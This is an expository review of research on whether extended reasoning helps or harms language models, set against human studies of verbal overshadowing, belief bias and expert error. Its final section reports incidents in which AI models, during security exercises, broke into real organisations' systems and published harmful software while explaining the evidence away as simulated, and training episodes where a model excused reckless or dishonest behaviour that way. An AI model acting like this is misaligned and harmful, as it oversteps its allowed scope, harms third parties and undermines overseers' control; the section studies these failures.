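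The study is a weaker test of long reasoning than its budgets suggest. Kraishan requested up to 8,192 tokens but also recorded how many the models used. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437, 575 and 620 tokens at the three positive budgets. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at each, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often did not keep to the limit, using about 1,300 to 1,600 regardless of its size. Only Claude Haiku 4.5's reasoning grew steadily longer as the budget rose, and it never got very long. Researchers who report only the requested budget could easily mistake one of these cases for another.

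Anchoring is the only bias here that might have a human counterpart, and reasoning did not remove it. A one-line instruction to repeat every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015, or about a tenth. With so few scenarios, the reduction falls just short of statistical significance.

Framing fails the direction test, because a developer who relied on the human research would predict an effect in the wrong direction. The reversal of loss aversion is harder to interpret. Kraishan notes that someone who always chose the option with the highest expected value would produce the same reversal. A large negative score on those scenarios could therefore reflect good decisions rather than a bias. Earlier studies with other methods found more human-like biases in models, and Kraishan could not establish why the results differ.

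### Recent models

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the newest closed models in these experiments, on 100 questions meant to be trivial for people, such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. Reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 77.3% to 80.3% and GPT-5.4's from 70.7% to 74.0%.

Tang also found that the models did worse with reasoning on in some of the 20 categories, and calls this an "overthinking paradox". GPT-5.4 dropped 26.7 points on simple physics, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 20 points on questions that depend on the exact scope of a word. But each category has only five questions, and the percentages imply about 15 answers per category, so a drop of 26.7 points is four answers. With 20 categories and two models, a few drops of that size could occur even if reasoning made no difference in any category.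 The overall gain is also small, but it is easier to believe because both models improved.

Reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 20 points on questions that exploit default assumptions, such as that a surgeon is a man. This gain also amounts to only about three answers, but it is consistent with the commuter example, which suggests that extra thought helps when the first idea comes from habit.

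Results from larger tests of open models are also mixed. Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026, *PERSO*) had models predict how a person on a Reddit debating forum would react to an argument. With reasoning on, the largest Qwen3.5 model, with 397 billion parameters, predicted emotions better (48.75% against 41.0%) and beliefs slightly worse (79.0% against 80.5%). The difference on beliefs is six questions out of 400, but the two smaller Qwen3.5 models also did slightly worse on beliefs with reasoning on. The largest drop was in predicting intentions, where the 35-billion-parameter model fell from 73.75% to 66.5%. Zamani and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps when the clues are subtle and only complicates the task when they are plain.

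*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest recent loss. It tested models on 800 strings of letters, asking whether each reads the same backwards, which a few lines of code can check perfectly. The table shows Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy with different numbers of solved examples in the prompt.

| Examples in the prompt | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% |
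| One | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% |

The difference with four examples is very unlikely to be due to chance. The model almost never called an ordinary string a palindrome. Its extra errors came from missing real palindromes. It recognised 91% of them with reasoning off and 77% with reasoning on.

Reasoning improved the model's accuracy when there were no examples but reduced it when there were some. The same figures can also be read as a test of examples as a teaching aid. Four examples raised accuracy with reasoning off and lowered it with reasoning on, which is the pattern of a full expertise reversal. This result comes from only one model and one task, however, and on this task and three other easy ones Gemma4-31B did about equally well with reasoning on or off. Switching reasoning on also changes the prompt's format and may draw on different training, so Larni and colleagues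 do not attribute the loss to the reasoning alone.

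## The same experiments run on people and on models

Most of the tasks in the previous section were designed for models, but Liu and colleagues took theirs from psychology. They adapted the six tasks on which thinking in words had made people do worse, and compared models' answers with and without chain of thought. If human failures are a guide to model failures, chain of thought should do more harm on these tasks than it usually does.

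The researchers recruited no new volunteers, so the human results come from the original experiments. They enlarged and altered the tasks so that models could attempt them. Three models took all six tasks, and the table shows how each did when answering directly and when using a chain of thought.

| Task | Guessing | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammars | 50% | 87.5% → 64.4% | 65.9% → 67.7% | 70.7% → 62.7% |
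| Matching faces | 20% | 64.0% → 51.2% | 97.8% → 94.8% | 44.0% → 29.6% |
| Labels with exceptions (rounds needed, fewer is better) | – | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Contradictory statements (largest set) | 50% | 53.2% → 93.9% | 65.2% → 67.5% | 62.7% → 58.8% |
| Tilted glasses | 25% | 38% → 40% | 42% → 38% | 42% → 38% |
| Choosing a flat (closest choices) | 25% | 47% → 45% | 50% → 62% | 35% → 50% |

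### Three tasks on which chain of thought did harm

For the grammar task, Liu and colleagues generated 100 sets of hidden rules. They gave a model 15 strings of letters that followed one set and had it classify a new string as valid or invalid. Half of the 4,400 new strings were valid, and the rest had one wrong letter. Chain of thought lowered accuracy in seven of the eight models that could answer with or without it, though three of the drops were only about two points, in models that were already not far above guessing.

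In one example, GPT-4o wrote that all the valid strings had seven letters, when several had five or six, and then rejected a valid string for having six. People who are told to look for rules may go wrong similarly by settling on a rule that is easy to state. But GPT-4o also miscounted, and models that read text in tokens often have trouble with individual letters, so part of the harm may come from a weakness that people don't share. A hint to look at pairs of neighbouring letters, which suits this kind of grammar, raised its accuracy with chain of thought only to 68.4%. This task produced the largest loss in models, but the human effect is one of the less reliable of the six.

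In the face task, a model saw a computer-generated face and had to pick the same person from five other pictures. All the faces in a problem fitted the same description, such as a young woman with long, curly brown hair. All six models did worse with chain of thought, although the smallest drop was two points and could easily be due to chance. The two weakest models scored worse than guessing because they often replied that every picture showed the same person, so their results mean little.

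Liu and colleagues also tried an easier version in which the candidates had different descriptions. GPT-4o fell from 61% to 32% on 100 problems, more than twice its drop on the original task. They take this as a sign that the result generalises, but it fits badly with the usual explanation of verbal overshadowing, which is that words cannot capture the differences between faces. If that were the cause, words should do less harm when the descriptions differ. The models could also see all the pictures while they answered, whereas the witnesses had to remember the robber. Both models and people therefore did worse on the face task, but there is little evidence that they did so for the same reason.

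The task with exceptions used lists of ten vehicles, each in class A or class B. One feature, such as whether the vehicle drives on glaciers or in jungles, predicted the class of eight of them. Only the licence plates identified all ten. The model guessed each vehicle's class, learned whether it was right, and repeated the list until it made no mistakes or had done 15 rounds. Its earlier guesses and the correct answers stayed in the conversation, so it could look them up.

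When it answered directly, GPT-4o usually had the whole list right by the second or third round. With chain of thought, it did better in the first round, when there was nothing to look up, but then stayed at about eight out of ten, the score expected from following the imperfect rule. It was capable of doing better. When the prompt told it to focus on the plate and check whether it had seen that plate before, it got a perfect score in the second round in all 15 trials, with or without chain of thought. Similarly, the chess players could find the shorter mate but kept looking at the familiar one.

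People are thought to do worse on this task because explaining draws them towards broad patterns. One variation casts doubt on that explanation for GPT-4o. It replaced the unique plates with two plate types that matched the two classes perfectly, so the broadest pattern was now correct. With chain of thought, GPT-4o still failed to reach a perfect score within seven rounds in 29 of 30 trials. When it answered directly, it needed 1.84 rounds on average. GPT-4o may have favoured glaciers and jungles because they seem like a sensible basis for classifying vehicles, which would make this a case of relying too much on priors.

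### Three tasks on which people and models differed

On the other three tasks, chain of thought had mixed effects or none. Liu and colleagues attribute each mismatch between people and models to something that one has and the other lacks.

In the experiment on contradictory statements, the psychologists had deliberately recruited people without training in logic, while models have read a great deal of it. Chain of thought could draw on that knowledge, and it raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 23 to 43 points on three sets of statements. But Claude 3 Opus did worse with it on all three sets, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse on two. The researchers suggest that the models best at answering directly had the most to lose, as people do. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate than Claude 3 Opus on every set when both answered directly, and chain of thought slightly improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores.

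People do better on tilted-glass problems when they imagine tilting the glass, but models have no experience of movement to draw on. The models had to choose which of four marks to fill a glass to, and none did reliably better or worse with chain of thought than when answering directly. The experiment had no equivalent of the condition that helped people, because a model that answers directly isn't imagining a movement.

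When choosing a flat, people had to remember dozens of facts they had seen only briefly. The models had 320 statements about four flats in their prompt and could add up the good and bad points. With chain of thought, both Claude models chose better, GPT-4o improved when the choice was easy but otherwise changed little, and Llama 3.1 70B did much worse because it often failed to give an answer.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the flats task favours models, and that deliberation might lead to worse choices in a version where the model forgets some of the facts. This is a general problem with the method, because adapting a task for models may remove what made people fail. In this case, though, people and models may well agree, since later experiments mostly failed to find that deliberation makes people choose worse flats.

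### Do human failures locate model failures better than chance?

Chain of thought did harm on three of the six tasks. This could be luck, so Liu and colleagues compared their results with an earlier survey by Sprague and colleagues. The survey contained 378 comparisons between direct answers and chain of thought, covering 14 models and many standard tests. The new study contained 50, one for each model on each task or set of problems. The researchers drew 50 comparisons at random from the survey, recorded the average fall in accuracy and the number of comparisons in which accuracy fell, and repeated this 100,000 times. No draw had a larger average fall than their own 50 results, and only 11 had at least as many falls. They conclude that looking for human failures is an efficient way to find tasks on which chain of thought does harm.

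The calculation treats the 50 results as independent, but they come from only six tasks. Fifteen are from the contradictory statements task and twelve from the flats task. Results on the same task tend to be similar, so a run of falls is less surprising than the test implies. The researchers also chose the tasks by hand, as the most representative of each kind of human failure, and someone else working from the same literature might have chosen others.

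The choice of baseline matters even more. Sprague and colleagues found that chain of thought helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems, and their survey includes many tests of that kind. Compared with that baseline, chain of thought would look bad on almost any set of tasks without much mathematics. A stricter test would use only tasks that are neither mathematical nor symbolic, and check whether the human results still predict which of them chain of thought harms.

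On average, chain of thought barely changed accuracy on the six tasks. Accuracy fell in 27 of the 47 comparisons that measured it (the other three counted rounds), but the average fall across all 47 was only 0.3 percentage points because the gains were large. Without the three results in which Llama often gave no answer, chain of thought raised accuracy by about two points on average. The resampling test is therefore good evidence that chain of thought lacks its usual benefit on these tasks, but much weaker evidence that a human failure predicts actual harm.

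The study's most quoted figure, a fall of 36.3 points, compares two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7% on 440 of the grammar problems. The researchers could not switch off its reasoning, so they compared it with GPT-4o answering directly, which scored 94%. Differences in training could account for part of the gap. GPT-4o itself fell to 62.5% with chain of thought on a subset of the same size, so most of the gap probably does reflect reasoning. But the subset was easier than average for GPT-4o, so its 23-point fall on the full set is a safer estimate of the effect of reasoning.

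### Similar tasks on newer models

These models all date from 2024, and later researchers have mostly tested related tasks instead of repeating the six. *The Curse of CoT*, a 2025 paper, reports results on inferring patterns from examples, which is similar to the grammar task. Chain of thought lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 91.9% to 81.7% on one test. It lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy by 16 points on another test but by almost nothing on a third, and it improved one small model's accuracy.

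Following a statistical pattern less closely can also be an advantage. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the idea that people learn implicit associations between social groups and traits much as they learn an artificial grammar. In some settings, reasoning reduced models' bias on tests of these associations by up to 91%. If this effect and the one on artificial grammars do have the same source, it is a failure only when we want the model to follow the pattern.

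The best recent evidence on verbal overshadowing comes from *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026), which tested 15 open models and six leading closed ones on questions about pictures, such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front. A short chain of thought clearly lowered accuracy in six of the eight open models tested on the main set of 2,850 questions, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. Much of the loss came from one set of drawings. Without that set, the chain of thought lowered accuracy in three models and raised it in one.

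Zhang then looked for the cause. Neutral filler text of the same length had little effect if it came in a separate turn of the conversation, and showing the picture again after the reasoning recovered less than one point. So the harm came from what the models wrote, not from the length of the text or from paying less attention to the picture. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) had suggested that a model attends less to a picture as its own text accumulates. That may still happen in long chains of reasoning, but it does not explain the losses in these short ones.

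The most informative experiment kept a model's written reasoning without its conclusion and replaced the picture with its mirror image, which reverses the correct answer to questions about left and right. When seven open models answered directly, swapping the picture changed their answers by 70 points on average, on a scale where 100 means that the answer always follows the picture. With their own reasoning in the prompt, the swap changed their answers by only 3.4 points. The models had mostly stopped using the picture once they had described it. Of the 3,014 answers that chain of thought changed from right to wrong on the overlapping shapes, 57% followed a false description, and another 24% followed a true description from which the model drew the wrong conclusion.

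This is close to Schooler's idea that a description displaces what a witness saw, and it is better evidence of a cause than the original face task provided. The parallel is limited, however. Liu and colleagues note that verbal overshadowing in people does not extend to things that are easy to put into words, and "the circle is in front of the square" is very easy to say. Zhang tested no people, but saying it would probably not make them do worse.

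The error also seems to be disappearing in the strongest models. A larger, 32-billion-parameter open model had the same weakness, but chain of thought did not hurt the six closed models. When Zhang gave Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 a picture that contradicted their own earlier description, they followed the picture, while three Chinese models run with reasoning off, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, followed the text. Models can apparently learn to look at a picture again after writing about it.

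Aggarwal and colleagues found that, with reasoning switched off, some models that have a reasoning mode do worse on numerical questions than older models without one. They suggest that training a model to reason may have weakened its direct answers. If so, researchers who repeat the six tasks on current models by comparing the two modes could miss a loss that Liu and colleagues' design would have detected.

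### Word pairs that mislead both

In 2025, Russin, Kim and colleagues, in *Step-by-step analogical reasoning in humans and neural networks*, gave people and models the same word puzzles. Each puzzle combines two analogies. For example, *library* is to *book* as *stable* is to *horse*, because the first holds the second, and *story* is to *building* as *layer* is to *cake*. The solver sees *library* and *story* together, then *book* and *building* in a shuffled order, then *stable* and *layer*, and has to choose the last pair. The most similar words belong together in some puzzles but not in this one, where matching *library* with *building* or *story* with *book* is wrong.

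In two online experiments, with 26 and 54 participants, misleading similarity made people slower and less accurate. It also lowered the accuracy of the three Llama models that were good enough at analogies for a meaningful comparison. The effect resembles the baseball fans' trouble with "plate" and "home". However, the two sets of puzzles used different words and were not paired, so other differences between them could account for some of the gap.

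The researchers expected step-by-step thinking to help. They let some people colour the words according to either way of matching them, or view one analogy at a time. These people took longer but were no more accurate overall. They did better if they spent more of their time on the correct matching, and in the first experiment there were signs that time spent on the wrong one made the misleading similarity harder to resist. Models did significantly worse when told to write out both matchings before answering. Russin and colleagues call their chain-of-thought results inconclusive, and the models were already old by 2025. Still, the human results suggest that the amount of thinking may predict little because its effect depends on which idea a person spends the time on.

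### Do token counts track human thinking time?

Other studies compare effort instead of errors. Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and their colleagues at MIT gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles with coloured grids. They timed the people and counted the models' reasoning tokens. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the problems that took people longest were also the ones on which models used the most tokens. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that, for DeepSeek-R1, the average correlation between tokens and response times was 0.57 among problems of the same type and 0.97 across the types. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because it is based on only seven points.

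People's response times may correlate with the number of tokens a model writes simply because long questions take people longer to read and may also lead models to write more. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tests this on problems that require finding the best explanation for something. Question length correlated strongly with people's response times (0.67). After the researchers adjusted for length, measured in either words or tokens, the link between response times and tokens written was still highly significant for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

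Other critics doubted that token counts measure effort at all, since models can write at length about 2 + 2. Hu and Wang responded by comparing easier and harder addition problems. People take longer to add three numbers than two, and carrying a digit slows them down when a sum is written in numerals but not reliably when it is written in words. Two GPT-OSS models wrote more on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons, and the larger model also reproduced the difference between numerals and words.

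Hu and Wang also ran the models at low, medium and high effort and found almost identical correlations with human times. They conclude that models learn during training how to divide their effort between problems. But the effort setting barely changed how much the models wrote, and made almost no difference on arithmetic. By the researchers' own reasoning, a stable correlation is weak evidence for this conclusion if the setting did not work.

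The token studies suggest that people and models tend to find the same problems demanding. They do not test whether extra thinking leads both into the same mistakes.

### Believable conclusions

Belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds true, is the best-documented match between people and models. One example is the argument that all students read, and some people who read write essays, so some students write essays. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the readers who write essays might not be students. People are much more likely to notice the flaw when "are professors" replaces "write essays". In a 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions 90% of the time.

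In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave people and several models new problems of this kind, written so that the models could not have memorised the answers. Both groups were more accurate when belief and logic agreed. As in earlier research on people, the main error was accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. People and models also tended to get the same individual problems wrong, even after the researchers accounted for problem type.

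The match was less close on a harder task, the Wason selection task. Four cards have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and they show D, F, 3 and 7. To test the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on its back, you have to turn over D and 7, but most people choose D and 3. Both people and models did better when the rule was familiar, such as a minimum drinking age. But the models were more accurate overall and made different mistakes. People often chose the two cards that the rule mentions, while models more often chose a card to which the rule does not apply, like the F. A developer could have used the human research to predict which version would be harder for a model, but not which wrong answer it would give.

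Familiarity made more difference to people who took longer to answer. The slowest 15%, who took over 80 seconds, did better than chance on the familiar rules but stayed close to chance on the abstract ones. Chain of thought, by contrast, sometimes helped strong models with the abstract rules, particularly when the prompt included examples of the right kind of reasoning, and so reduced the effect of familiarity. We would expect this result in models if priors caused the error, and it is the opposite of what happened in the grammar task.

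Larger models were more accurate but not consistently less biased. Lampinen and colleagues saw similar effects in the newer Gemini models they added. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found belief bias in most of the models it covers. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites research that extends the finding to other forms of logical argument. These results don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would perform.

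Some human-like errors have largely disappeared in later models. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023) describes 150 trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a colony that doubles in size every day takes 60 days to fill a space. The space was half full on day 59, but the tempting answer is day 30. The earliest models mostly gave answers that made no sense. Larger ones gave the tempting answer, as people do, and then the error largely disappeared in ChatGPT. Testing only the models before ChatGPT would have suggested that models make more human-like mistakes as they grow.

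### Few experts among the participants

Hardly any of these studies tested human experts. Russin and colleagues recruited their participants online, and Liu and colleagues relied on experiments with people who had no special training in the tasks. The comparisons therefore show how models resemble people in general, but they don't show that models fail in the way skilled people do.

Evidence from skilled people suggests that training usually helps on these tasks. Earlier research that Lampinen and colleagues cite found that people with more mathematical education do better on the abstract card problem, although even academic mathematicians solved it less than half the time. The errors therefore come from the difficulty of the problem, which expertise only partly overcomes, and not from expertise itself.

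Skill may also change the relationship between effort and difficulty. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025) found that, in more than 12 million online games, stronger players were better at saving their thinking time for positions where it would improve the move. A model whose token counts match the response times of ordinary volunteers may therefore divide its effort less well than an expert would.

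## Records of failures in professional practice and in deployed models

Most of the comparisons between people and models so far involved volunteers answering test questions. Professional records cover experts doing the work they trained for, and logs of AI systems cover models working on tasks that can last for hours. But people tend to collect cases that went wrong and judge them after learning the outcome. Both practices can make a cause of error look more common or more harmful than it is.

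### Doctors who settle too early

*Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors by internists. The patient was harmed in 90 cases and died in 33. Faults in the doctors' thinking contributed to 74% of the errors, and faults in the system, such as poor communication, contributed to 65%. The most common single cause was premature closure, in which a doctor reaches a diagnosis and stops considering reasonable alternatives. Lack of knowledge was an uncommon cause.

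Premature closure sounds like what happened to the chess players who found a familiar checkmate and soon stopped looking for a quicker one. But Graber and colleagues took their cases from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports, so every case was an error, and errors alone cannot show how risky it is to settle early. Suppose doctors settle quickly in 900 of 1,000 cases and are wrong in 5% of them. In the other 100, which are harder, they keep considering alternatives and are wrong in 20%. A review of the errors would include 45 quick diagnoses and 20 slow ones. Settling early would look like the main cause of error, even though the quick diagnoses were a quarter as likely to be wrong.

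Hindsight also biases reviewers' judgments. A reviewer who knows that a patient had a blood clot in the lung will notice the lines in the notes that pointed to one, and may conclude that the doctor stopped thinking too soon. If the patient had only pulled a muscle, as the doctor thought, the same notes would look like efficient work.

Estimates of how often doctors get a diagnosis wrong vary with the method. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, puts typical estimates at 10% to 15% overall, with about 5% in radiology and 12% in emergency medicine. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* cites a range of 8.0% to 22.8% for major errors found at autopsy, but autopsies cover only patients who died, and usually only some of them. Schiff, Hasan and colleagues (2009), in *Diagnostic Error in Medicine*, collected 583 errors by surveying clinicians, who could report only the errors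 they had discovered and remembered. None of these figures measures how many patients were misdiagnosed because a doctor settled on a diagnosis too early.

It is also unclear whether premature closure is an expert's mistake. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* includes the doctors' own explanations, which most retrospective studies lack. Premature closure was again among the most common errors, but the paper mentions other work suggesting that poor diagnostic skills may underlie it. If so, doctors who settle on a diagnosis too early may have too little expertise rather than too much.

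Experiments can show people settling on an answer early as it happens. In a randomised experiment, *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, students who saw misleading information early in a case spent less time on the case, although weighing two diagnoses should have taken them longer. The researchers blame the misleading information rather than the early stop, and suggest that people with less knowledge are more susceptible to such information.

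There is little evidence about how premature closure changes with experience. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, newly qualified doctors reached the right diagnosis in 57 of 67 simulated emergencies. Their estimated odds of premature closure fell during the internship year, but the evidence was too weak to establish a change. We can't infer much about doctors with decades of practice from a single year.

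### Years in practice

In 2005 Niteesh Choudhry, Robert Fletcher and Stephen Soumerai reviewed 62 evaluations of how doctors' performance varied with their age or years in practice. In 32 of them, performance fell with experience on every measure, and in another 13 it fell on some measures. Only two found improvement and no decline.

Many of these evaluations tested whether doctors knew or followed current guidelines, which puts anyone who trained before the guidelines existed at a disadvantage. Older doctors also trained in a different period, so comparing them with younger doctors cannot separate the effects of long experience from those of an older education. Comparisons between language models from different years have the same weakness.

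Patients' survival is a better measure. In a 2017 study of American hospital patients aged 65 and over, Yusuke Tsugawa and colleagues found that 10.8% of those treated by doctors under 40 died within 30 days, compared with 12.1% of those treated by doctors aged 60 or over. The difference disappeared among doctors who treated many patients. Entrenched habits should affect busy older doctors at least as much as those who see few patients, so lack of recent practice is probably a better explanation. A similar study of surgeons found slightly lower death rates among the patients of older surgeons.

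### Experts who predict politics

Forecasting records largely avoid hindsight bias, because researchers write down each prediction before anyone knows the outcome. In the best-known study, the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported that specialists were hardly more accurate about their own subject than experts from other fields. Simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, did better than either group.

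How the experts thought mattered more than their credentials. "Hedgehogs", who explained events through one big idea, did worse than "foxes", who drew on many. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts about their own speciality, perhaps because they knew enough to fit almost any fact into their theory. Of the forecasting results, this one comes closest to showing that knowledge strengthens a misleading prior.

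Another of Tetlock's findings looks more like a result of too much deliberation. When he asked experts to imagine in detail several ways a country's future might unfold, they judged each one more likely, until their probabilities added up to more than 100% and their forecasts became less accurate. The foxes were more prone to this error, apparently because they found it easier to imagine alternatives.

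The economist Bryan Caplan objected in 2007 that Tetlock had avoided questions experts would find too easy, where they would most clearly beat other people. Experts from other fields are also hardly novices, and a group of Berkeley students with only short briefings did much worse than the professionals. The study is therefore good evidence that extra specialisation added little on hard political questions, but it only weakly supports the claim that knowledge makes forecasts worse. In later forecasting tournaments that Tetlock helped to run, people who updated their predictions often were more accurate, so continued thought can help when new evidence keeps arriving.

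### Coding agents that plan instead of acting

An AI agent is a model that repeatedly takes an action, such as running a program, reads the result and decides what to do next. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied about 4,000 attempts by 19 models to fix real software faults. They defined overthinking as relying on internal reasoning instead of seeking or using outside feedback. This is a third meaning of the word, and an agent can overthink in this sense without writing much.

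Claude Sonnet 3.5 read the log of each attempt and scored it from 0 to 10, without information about whether the fix had worked. It looked for three patterns:

- plans that keep growing but that the agent never carries out
- several dependent actions at once, with no pause to see whether the first one worked
- stopping on the strength of a prediction instead of a check.

Four human experts scored 20 of the logs, and their scores correlated strongly with the model's.

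Models with higher average scores fixed fewer faults. Each additional point in average score was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 16 percentage points lower among the others. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and the others 2.2, a ratio of about 1.6, much smaller than the "nearly three times" reported in the paper's introduction.

Weakness may cause models both to overthink and to fail. In both model families that came in several sizes, the smaller models had higher overthinking scores. OpenAI's o1 scored 2.8 at low reasoning effort and 2.4 at high effort, and it fixed more faults at high effort (29.1% against 21.0%). Overthinking therefore decreased with both model size and requested reasoning, which counts against it under the persistence test. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues,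 2026) classes these endless plans as overthinking and reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, though the two o1 settings show only a rise.

Comparing attempts by the same model at the same fault gives stronger evidence, because the difficulty of the fault cannot explain the difference. When Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 at low effort twice on each fault and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, success rose from 21.0% to 27.3%. It rose to 30.3% with three attempts. But an agent that is already failing may start to send several commands at once or give up, so a high overthinking score could be a result of failure rather than its cause.

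Some of the overthinking also came from how the agent was connected to its tools. When o1 could send commands through a built-in tool-use format, its success at high effort rose to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. Such a large drop from a change of interface is a reason to doubt that the overthinking was mainly a habit of the model's reasoning.

### When thinking replaces looking

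*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of how thinking can keep an agent from checking the facts. The study used teams of small Qwen3 models, in which one model planned the work and others searched the web, ran code or read files.

In three examples, the team did worse when the planning model reasoned first. In one, the model tried to solve a computing problem by reasoning alone and never ran the code it needed. In another, it worded its search to confirm an existing assumption about the answer, while the version without reasoning used a neutral query and found the answer at once. In the third, it concluded that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without trying to open it. The second example illustrates how a prior can affect which evidence a model sees, rather than how it interprets that evidence.

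These are single cases from a model with 8 billion parameters, and Żywot and colleagues do not report how common each kind is. Reasoning by the planner helped much more often than it hurt, raising accuracy from 12.7% to 23.0% on GAIA, a test that requires tools, and from 20% to 55% on competition mathematics. The planner improved on the mathematics problems even though it stopped using tools altogether, so skipping a tool is often the right decision. Without reasoning, one team called a nonexistent video tool 15 times in a row.

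The researchers also found cases of the opposite mistake, where a search returned a wrong fact and the model used it instead of the correct one it had remembered. Telling these agents always to trust outside evidence over their own knowledge would prevent some errors and cause others.

### What laboratories advise about effort

Companies that run models for millions of customers are well placed to notice if extra reasoning does harm. Anthropic and OpenAI both let customers set a model's reasoning effort. Both suggest less effort for simple work, but mainly to save time and money.

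Anthropic's *Effort* recommends the lowest of five effort levels for simpler tasks. For Claude Fable 5.2, it advises customers to start at the middle level, "high", because that level already gives most of the gain in capability and further gains are uneven. It warns of harm only for an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whose highest setting "can lead to overthinking" on some tasks that need a fixed output format or less intelligence. The company gives no figures.

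OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* suggests reducing effort for routine follow-up requests and says that GPT-6 Astra may test a small change to a program more broadly than necessary. For customers moving to the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI recommended keeping their current effort setting at first, then comparing it with one level lower. This is sensible because a customer's own tasks are a better guide than a general rule.

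Too little effort can cause the same mistakes that Żywot and colleagues attribute to thinking. Anthropic says that in long agent tasks at the lowest effort setting, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, stop early or leave out a check. Besides reasoning, the effort setting affects how many files a model reads and how much it verifies, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. A customer who gets better results at a lower setting therefore cannot tell whether less thinking or less checking caused the improvement.

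### Models that explained away the evidence

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems. The models were doing security exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository while repeatedly writing that everything around it was simulated.

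A fixed prior seems to explain this well. The instructions described a closed exercise, and the model interpreted what it found as part of one. Without that context, it could recognise the evidence. When fresh copies of the model were shown the results of its actions one at a time, they judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated the evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. An internal research model showed a smaller gap, 66% against 31%, while it was deliberating about whether its surroundings were real.

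The timing fits less well with the idea that the belief came from the instructions, because such a belief should have been strongest at the start. Investigators replayed the record and paused it at several points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might peaked at about 88% shortly after the model had committed to its plan. It then fell to about 15%, and later to almost nothing for a long stretch. The model's stated belief seems to have strengthened after it chose a course of action.

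Investigators also edited the records and let the models continue from that point. The table shows the most informative results.

| Model | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | More signs that the systems were real | Said they might be real far more often (11% → 88%), but acted against them about as often (roughly 45%) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | Never continued by the original route |
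| Claude Mythos 5 | Reminder of which systems were in scope | Stopped 90% of the time if the reminder had just appeared, 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Research model | Permission to abandon an impossible task | Always gave up soon after its target disappeared; gave up 40% of the time at a later point |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Proof that the company was a long-established business | Little change in how often it acted (69% → 67%) |
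| Claude Opus 4.7 | Notice that access was not permitted | Acted much less often (69% → 23%) |

The first row is the strongest evidence that a fixed prior is not the whole explanation, because better evidence changed what Claude Mythos 5 wrote about its surroundings but hardly changed what it did. The third row suggests momentum, since a few turns of the model's own activity were enough to weaken a clear instruction. The fourth suggests that the research model kept going partly because it saw no acceptable way to stop. In the incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model tried several times to stop, but the command for stopping did not work.

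Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company, so a belief that it was in a simulation cannot explain what it did. It assumed the company was part of the exercise and almost never questioned whether it had permission.

Training may have led Anthropic's models to expect simulated tasks, because many of their training tasks are simulated and the conclusion "this isn't real" has usually been right. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Claude Mythos 5 used this conclusion to excuse reckless or dishonest behaviour. The behaviour became less common during training, and Anthropic found no single root cause. A version trained on more exercises about respecting limits showed less biased reasoning, which suggests that greater capability does not make the problem unavoidable.

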